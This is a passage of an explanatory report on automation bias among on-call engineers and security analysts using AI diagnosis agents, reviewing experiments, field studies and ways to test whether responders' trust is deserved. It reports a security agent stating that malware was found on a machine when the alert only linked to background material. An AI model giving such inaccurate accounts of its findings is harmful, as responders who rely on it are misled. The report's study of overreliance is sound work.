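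Workload may matter as much as time pressure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. An engineer who has been awake since the previous morning and is also answering questions from customer support meets at least two of these conditions.

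A more reliable tool can make each remaining mistake more dangerous, because responders may be more likely to accept that mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 100 incidents and responders accept a tenth of its wrong answers, or five. If a new version is wrong in only 10 of 100 incidents but responders accept half of its wrong answers, they still accept five, although the new version is much more useful because it is right far more often.

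### Does expertise protect responders?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies to find out why results on AI assistance conflict. Studies of similar tools reach different conclusions about whether domain experts show automation bias. The survey reports that these experts rely less on an AI's explanation of a single recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data. It also criticises researchers for running too few tests with the tools' intended users, so experiments on students and online workers may be a poor guide to how specialists behave.

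The medical results on experience are also mixed. In the pathology study, experts with over 15 years of experience relied on the AI less than those with under five, by about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. The radiologists were also experts doing a version of their own job, but wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced of them. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so a responder's confidence after reading a report is not a sign that she has checked it.

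Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in technology and decision-making explains their better results. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had reportedly been tested extensively, compared with 4.6% when it was reportedly still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. A team would want responders who know a tool's track record to take it into account as the cadets did.

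The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience with AI. The study can't separate the effect of training from the effects of the test date or of who chooses to attend a military academy.

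An on-call responder's expertise also varies from one service to the next. Ines has run the checkout for years but may never have looked inside the card network's software. If the tool names that software as the cause, her expertise is closer to the public's than to the radiologists'.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Accepting a suggestion is often easier than correcting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 online workers extracted greenhouse gas emissions figures from tables in company reports. Each worker handled ten tables, each with a sentence beside it giving the AI's answer. Expert annotators had already established the correct figures.

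The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a study in which workers corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The researchers had surveyed the workers' attitudes at least a week earlier and presented the task as unrelated, which made the survey less likely to influence how people worked.

Incident tools can easily create the same imbalance. Suppose the bookshop's tool puts a button for rolling back the release beside its suggestion, while choosing another cause requires opening two other programs and typing a reason for the incident record. Ines has an incentive to press the button even if she has doubts. The team could make both choices equally easy by putting the comparison of servers beside the button and letting her reject the suggestion with one click.

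The size of the effect may differ for responders. The online workers mostly risked their own time, while a responder who accepts a wrong cause prolongs the outage and has to deal with the consequences.

### Warnings, accountability and a second person

Skitka's report also describes a second experiment, which tested several remedies with 144 students on the same kind of simulator, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's recommendations against the instruments, and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify them, but was first taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

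| Instructions | Wrong recommendations followed, of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation reliably reduced how often students followed wrong recommendations, and even the group that received it followed 43% of them. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" with every recommendation had no reliable effect, and neither did having a second person. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

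This result counts against the standard notice that AI can make mistakes and that users should check its output. Showing new on-call engineers a few of the tool's past wrong diagnoses, and how a responder could have caught each one, would be closer to the explanation that worked. But Alberdi and colleagues point out that organisations tend to respond to apparent over-reliance with training or new procedures, which don't address all of its causes. For example, if the tool has no access to the payment database and its report omits this, the remedy is to fix the report.

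Results are mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. An on-call engineer already has that responsibility, so reminding her of it may have little effect.

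The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. If Ines says in an incident review that she saw the retries rising before she restored the old setting, she may sincerely remember seeing what she had only read about in the tool's report. A record of the queries she ran would be better evidence of what she checked.

### Forming a hypothesis before seeing the tool's

A different remedy is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion to appear, or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. But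 people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

The obvious objection to working alone before seeing the list is that it could prolong an outage. In the earlier model, with a 40-minute search and two-minute checks, a list saves 8.5 minutes on average. If Ines first works alone for five minutes and makes normal progress, the list saves 6.4 minutes, so waiting adds about two minutes. Preventing one 30-minute mistake in every 14 incidents would make up for that. If she makes no progress in those five minutes, waiting adds all five.

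A slow tool doesn't need a deliberate delay before it shows its answer. While JustDiag or Anthropic's agent is still investigating, responders have several minutes to write down their own hypotheses and lose almost no time by doing so. A fast tool that starts with the alert may post its answer in the channel before anyone has looked at a graph. The pathologists and cadets always made their own judgments first, so their error rates may underestimate those of responders who read the tool's answer first.

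The bookshop could hide the tool's answer until Ines has posted a hypothesis, but at three in the morning she might type "database?" just to get past the screen. The tool could instead show the evidence at once and the suggested cause a few minutes later. Ines could then form a hypothesis from the facts that purchases are failing on every server and that retries have risen. This arrangement still needs testing with responders.

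Writing down a hypothesis also risks confirmation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how clinicians with this bias give too much weight to evidence for their presumed diagnosis and ignore evidence against it. If Ines has told her colleagues that the card network is to blame, she may dismiss a tool that correctly identifies the retry setting as the cause. Asking her for two hypotheses and an observation that would distinguish between them might reduce the risk.

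### What may not carry over to an outage

The students in Skitka's study repeatedly handled a few familiar kinds of event. An incident responder may see only a few serious incidents in a month, each different from the last. Because these incidents are rare, she could be more alert than someone an hour into a repetitive task, or she could have too little practice to recognise a bad suggestion.

The students also knew their instruments were perfect, so following the aid when a gauge contradicted it was plainly a mistake. But Ines's dashboards can be late, incomplete or wrong. If the tool reports that the payment database is overloaded and a graph shows it idle, the graph may have stopped updating. A responder who trusts the tool over the graph isn't necessarily biased.

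Responders get faster feedback during an outage than participants did in most of these experiments. The cadets learned whether they were right only in the practice rounds, but Ines can see within minutes whether a rollback has helped. This should limit the harm from many commission errors, provided the action is reversible and nothing else explains the recovery. It helps much less with omission errors, because once the old retry setting is back and purchases go through, Ines sees nothing on her screen that would prompt her to check the sales report.

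Responders often work in teams, but the experiment with pairs is a weak guide to how well a team catches mistakes, because the second student watched the same screen while solving up to 75 multiplication problems. In a real incident, one engineer may read database logs while another compares servers, so each can find evidence against the other's theory. The team at Etsy tested several hypotheses, but it might have come up with fewer if everyone had first read the same AI report.

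Most of the experiments also tested a single recommendation that people could compare with a gauge, an image or a table. A diagnosis agent may run dozens of queries before it reports a cause, and it could make a mistake in any of them. Fluent prose could make the mistake harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that generative models' confident language increases automation bias, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

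An agent's early choices can also lead to both kinds of error at once. Suppose the bookshop's agent starts by searching only for changes made since 02:30, and concludes that the retry setting is the only cause. Ines counts the retries, confirms that they rose after 02:55, and accepts the report. Her check was sound, but the agent's search could not have found the sales report, which has run every night for years.

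## How does responders' trust develop, and how can a team test whether it is deserved?

After such an outage, Ines would remember the agent as right. She would learn that it had missed the sales report only if the review later that week uncovered the mistake. Her trust in the tool develops from what she sees during incidents, which is only part of what it got right or wrong.

### Short records and old records

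*ARGUS* reports on six engineers, none of whom trusted the tool unconditionally. All wanted to see a series of correct outputs before they let it do more. This is sensible, but someone on call collects such a record slowly. Suppose the bookshop has five serious incidents a month and eight responders, and its tool names the right cause 60% of the time. After eight months, each responder has handled about five incidents with the tool. There is a 48% chance that at least one responder has seen five right answers in a row, and a 75% chance that at least one found that the tool's first two answers were wrong. Two such responders could form opposite opinions of the same tool from their own experience.

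The responder who saw five successes may stop checking the suggestions, and the one who began with two failures may stop reading them, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes people who ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether, sometimes because of its past errors. Both habits tend to last, because someone who doesn't check rarely discovers a mistake, and someone who doesn't read the suggestions never sees the tool improve.

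Trust can also lag behind a change in the tool or the service. Suppose Ines judges the tool by the last ten incidents she handled, and the bookshop then reorganises its services, which lowers the tool's accuracy from 60% to 30%. Eight months later, after five more incidents, the tool will have been right in an average of 4.5 of her last ten, so she would still expect it to be right 45% of the time.

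Her behaviour may not reveal any of this. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing Lee and See (2004), note that reliance doesn't depend only on trust, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort.

### An agent that remembers corrections

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the engineers who run Amazon's coding assistant Kiro use it to investigate alarms. This is a vendor's report on its own product, and the team chose the examples.

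In the main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling midway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call answered with one sentence. Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but its diagnosis still named two possible causes, a software bug and capacity scaling. The engineer had to decide which to act on.

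Several features should make the agent's mistakes easier to find and less harmful. Every claim it posts links to the query behind it. It has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its calls to other software only read data. For ambiguous questions, it asks models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. But the engineers can change the model that leads an investigation, so what a responder has learned about the agent may no longer apply.

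When an engineer corrects the agent, the software stores the correction as a lesson and adds it to every later session. That would be a good reason for trust to grow, since the agent should not repeat the mistake. However, the software once saved raw ticket comments as lessons because it accepted whatever text was pending. The team then added a format check for each lesson and a nightly clean-up. The format check can stop a stray comment, but it would still accept a correctly formatted lesson that names the wrong cause.

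### Seventeen weeks with eight engineers

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) of Amazon Web Services followed a team of eight on-call engineers responsible for a data reporting service. Their agent, which used the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7, read each new ticket, consulted the team's runbooks and other sources, and posted a first assessment after a median of 36 seconds. In the second phase, it also compared that assessment with how the engineers had resolved the ticket and suggested changes to the runbooks.

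The study covered 232 tickets. The averages in the table are calculated from the weekly figures, which count whole days.

| | First phase, 8 weeks | Second phase, 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets from automatic alarms | 68 | 135 |
| Average days to resolve them | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Tickets from customers | 9 | 20 |
| Average days to resolve them | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Changes to the runbooks | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

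D'Antonio and Xie conclude that the agent helped engineers resolve incidents faster, but the average time alarm tickets stayed open varied widely. In the first phase, it was 2.7 days in week one, 12.9 in week three and 0.7 in week eight, and in week seven of the second phase it was 8.8. These changes are weak evidence of the agent's effect because the researchers had no comparison group and give no figures from before it arrived. They acknowledge that many other things affect how long a ticket stays open, and wish they had measured the time to a diagnosis.

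The runbook suggestions didn't lead to more changes either. The team made fewer in the second phase, although it had twice as many tickets.

The engineers nonetheless praised the agent after the first phase, and after the second they pushed to keep it for the long term. Their enthusiasm held up, or even grew, while the average ticket took slightly longer to resolve, which a manager who asked only for opinions would not have learned. However, the study didn't measure trust, and ticket times may miss real benefits, such as less tedious work.

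### When a wrong cause enters the record

D'Antonio and Xie advise teams to keep an agent from reading its own feedback. They warn that if an agent writes a wrong assessment and later reads it, this will reinforce the error and lead the agent to bad solutions.

A responder can defeat this precaution without noticing. Suppose the newcomer in the lost-cache outage accepts Claude's explanation and closes the incident with "growing demand" as its cause. Claude's guess is now on record as an engineer's conclusion. The next time the cache fails, a tool that searches past incidents will find this one, with the same symptoms and a cause recorded as confirmed, and will repeat the mistake with higher confidence. A backtest would also score "growing demand" as correct and mark down a better model that named the cache.

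The bookshop could reduce the risk by recording who proposed each cause and what evidence confirmed it, and by allowing "unknown" as an entry. Recovery alone should not count as confirmation.

### One hundred suggestions

To test whether its trust is deserved, a team has to compare responders' actions with the confirmed causes of the incidents. For each incident, software can log the responder's first hypothesis, the evidence she opened, her final decision, and the cause reviewers later confirmed. She has to enter her hypothesis before she sees the tool's answer, and the reviewers should work from the data rather than the tool's report.

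Suppose the bookshop does this for 100 incidents, and the tool suggests one cause for each and is right 60 times. A second company uses an equally accurate tool.

| | Bookshop | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and right | 48 | 32 |
| Accepted, but wrong | 14 | 30 |
| Rejected, but right | 12 | 28 |
| Rejected, and wrong | 26 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 62% | 62% |

The acceptance rates are identical, but the bookshop's responders accepted 80% of the right suggestions and 35% of the wrong ones, while the second company's accepted 53% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. The second company's responders correctly accepted or rejected 42 suggestions out of 100, fewer than the 50 expected if they had chosen at random.

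If the two companies counted every accepted suggestion as right and every rejected one as wrong, both would conclude that the tool is right 62% of the time. This is close to the true figure of 60%, but the second company would have mislabelled 58 of its 100 suggestions.

Acceptance also doesn't show that the tool influenced anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that measures of agreement include cases in which people would have reached the same answer on their own. Some researchers therefore count how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's. Suppose Ines and her colleagues had already written down the right cause in 28 of the 48 incidents in which they accepted a right suggestion. The tool could then have supplied the cause in at most 20. If they had also started with the right cause in five of the 14 incidents in which they accepted a wrong suggestion, those five would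 be the clearest cases of automation bias.

A team can use the log of opened evidence to spot possible overreliance that the other columns can't show. A responder who accepts 20 suggestions without opening any evidence may be right 16 times only because the tool was right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest treating heavy reliance with little checking as a possible sign of overreliance, even when the usual measures look good.

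The software could also prompt responders to estimate, before the outcome is known, how likely a suggestion is to be right. If the bookshop's responders estimate 80% on average and the tool is right 60% of the time, they trust it too much.

### What security analysts kept

Acceptance is harder to define when a tool writes a whole report. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied this in the security operations centre of a large university, where analysts review alerts and decide which ones need action. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built an agent that looks up the relevant records and drafts the report that closes a ticket. Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months. Six of them used it on 108 tickets, and three of the six handled 100 of those tickets.

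| What the analyst kept in the final report | Share of tickets |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 91% |
| The verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 67% |
| The recommendation | 69% |

Analysts removed the agent's proposed action in 34 tickets, often while keeping nearly all of its evidence. A company that reported only the 91% would give the false impression that analysts almost always agreed with the agent.

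In most of the disagreements, the agent was more cautious than the analysts. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same rule, which flags a service that lets people reach their own computer from outside the network. Analysts knew that students at this university routinely set up such connections, but the agent had no way to look that up.

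In only seven tickets, the agent said malicious and the analyst said benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one of these a clear error by the agent, which had reported a piece of malware as though someone had found it on the machine, when the alert had only linked to a page about it as background. They regard the other six as judgement calls. Nobody independently established the true answer for all the tickets, so we can't use the study's results to fill in the four rows of the bookshop's table.

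The study does document an abrupt change in trust. In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three tickets. They always attached screenshots of their sources to their own reports, but the agent gave the same information as text. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup. The researchers then made the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted, and over the next nine weeks analysts used the agent on 105 tickets. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive because three tickets are a poor baseline. Still, the analysts' reaction makes sense, because the model could have invented the text but not the screenshots.

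A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but not that the lookup was relevant. The agent also looked up malware that was never on the machine, and a screenshot of a genuine page about that malware would have made the false report look better supported.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of the time they spent on tickets. The researchers compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand, which may be too high or too low. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent.

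### Drills with planted errors

Real incidents may not provide enough wrong suggestions to learn from, and the true cause sometimes stays unknown. A drill solves both problems because its organisers can choose the wrong suggestion and know the true cause.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used planted errors to test a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono, who works at Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside the company to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails on a survey platform and earned more for being fast and accurate. The first group worked without the agent. The second saw its verdicts and could open its explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the same order but didn't know that an AI was involved.

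The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. Each queue contained one malicious email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious". To make the errors believable, he took explanations from similar emails and made sure they did not obviously conflict with the emails he attached them to.

| | With verdicts | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised malicious emails, verdict right | 88% | 82% |
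| Recognised harmless emails, verdict right | 86% | 65% |
| Missed the malicious email, verdict wrong | 46% | 17% |
| Misjudged the harmless email, verdict wrong | 54% | 48% |

Only the differences in the two middle rows are statistically reliable. Correct "not malicious" verdicts helped the analysts, but incorrect ones nearly tripled the share who missed an attack. The analysts had some reason to rely on these verdicts, because Bono had told them that such verdicts were right 95% of the time.

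Bono concludes that analysts don't simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails are malicious, but the data are too thin to show this. Each person saw only one false alarm, and the result is compatible with an increase of 20 percentage points. The order of the emails could also explain the rise in missed attacks. Analysts with the agent saw a run of malicious emails and then the planted one somewhere among 19 harmless ones, while analysts with no agent saw it at a random point. The group that didn't know about the AI had the same order as the analysts with the agent, so comparing these two groups would isolate the effect of the verdict, but Bono's table compares only with people who had no agent.

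He recommends showing analysts only the emails that the agent considers malicious, as the product does. If the agent made no mistakes, analysts would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as they would without it. Under more pessimistic assumptions, they would find about three times as many. But nobody would check the other emails for attacks the agent missed, and analysts working without the agent caught 83% of the planted attacks.

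The bookshop could run similar drills by replaying data from past outages and planting errors in the tool's suggestions. The tool would name a plausible wrong cause in half of the replays with planted errors and no cause in the other half. The team would need about 40 replays of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in missed attacks. Eight responders could complete these in five months if each did two a month. They would also need replays with right suggestions, or they would learn to reject everything. The team should tell responders that drills contain planted errors, and should never plant one in a real outage.

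### Why trials during real incidents are rare

A drill can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real outage or the noise of real data, so the bookshop could also run a randomised test during real incidents. The tool would investigate every incident, and software would randomly choose whether to show its answer immediately or ten minutes later. Ines could still ask for a delayed answer early. When comparing the two groups, the team would keep incidents with early requests in the delayed group. People ask when they are stuck, so leaving those incidents out would make the delayed group look too good.

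This test needs many incidents. If the time to end an outage has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the team would need nearly 400 incidents in each group to have a good chance of detecting a saving of eight minutes. At five incidents a month, filling both groups would take 13 years. A large company could finish in months, and a small one could use the same design to study more frequent events, such as whether responders open the evidence.

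This may be partly why controlled trials with on-call engineers are so scarce, if any exist. Most field studies of security analysts also describe how they use AI rather than test its effect. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes one in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 41% of their conversations were one-offs, and only some analysts kept using the model. The study didn't measure whether their investigations improved. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners, who attributed over-reliance more to human factors than to the models. Interviews can't show how often over-reliance happens, though.

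*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes a sequence of tests that a team could adapt. The team starts with controlled tasks, then replays past incidents and simulates attacks. Next, it runs a supervised pilot in real work, tracking how often analysts accept the tool's leads and how well their trust matches the tool's performance. The last step is limited use in production. The paper also recommends having the same people do matched tasks with and without the tool, which requires fewer participants because each person's skill affects both results.

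### Can responders lose the ability to check?

All these tests assume that responders can recognise a wrong answer, an ability that may fade if they stop diagnosing incidents themselves. Palcuie also asked, in the talk, how to use AI on call without eroding expertise. There seems to be no direct evidence from operations that this erosion happens. Ibrahim and colleagues list a decline in doctors' diagnostic ability among the long-term risks of AI, but they don't measure it.

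They argue by comparing language models with calculators. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. But language models are not yet reliable, and people need the skills they might lose, such as critical reasoning, to notice when a model is wrong.

This is worse for someone on call because serious incidents are infrequent. Each of the bookshop's responders handles seven or eight a year. If the tool settles 60% of them, each person has about three left to diagnose, probably the harder ones.

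Newcomers may have more to lose than experts, because they might never acquire the skill. The university's analysts had worked through many alerts about outside connections themselves, so they knew that students often set up such connections. Its managers gave the agent only to people they considered experienced, because such people would be more likely to catch its mistakes. All of them had worked there for at least six months. However, D'Antonio and Xie report that new engineers learned procedures faster by watching the agent's suggestions during incidents. They offer no measurements, and learning a procedure is different from learning to notice when it doesn't fit.

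The bookshop could measure the effect with the replays in which the tool names no cause. If Ines needs 20 minutes to diagnose such replays this year and 35 minutes for equally difficult ones next year, she may be losing practice. The team could then have her investigate some minor incidents without the tool's answer. This would do customers little harm and add to the record of what she can do alone.
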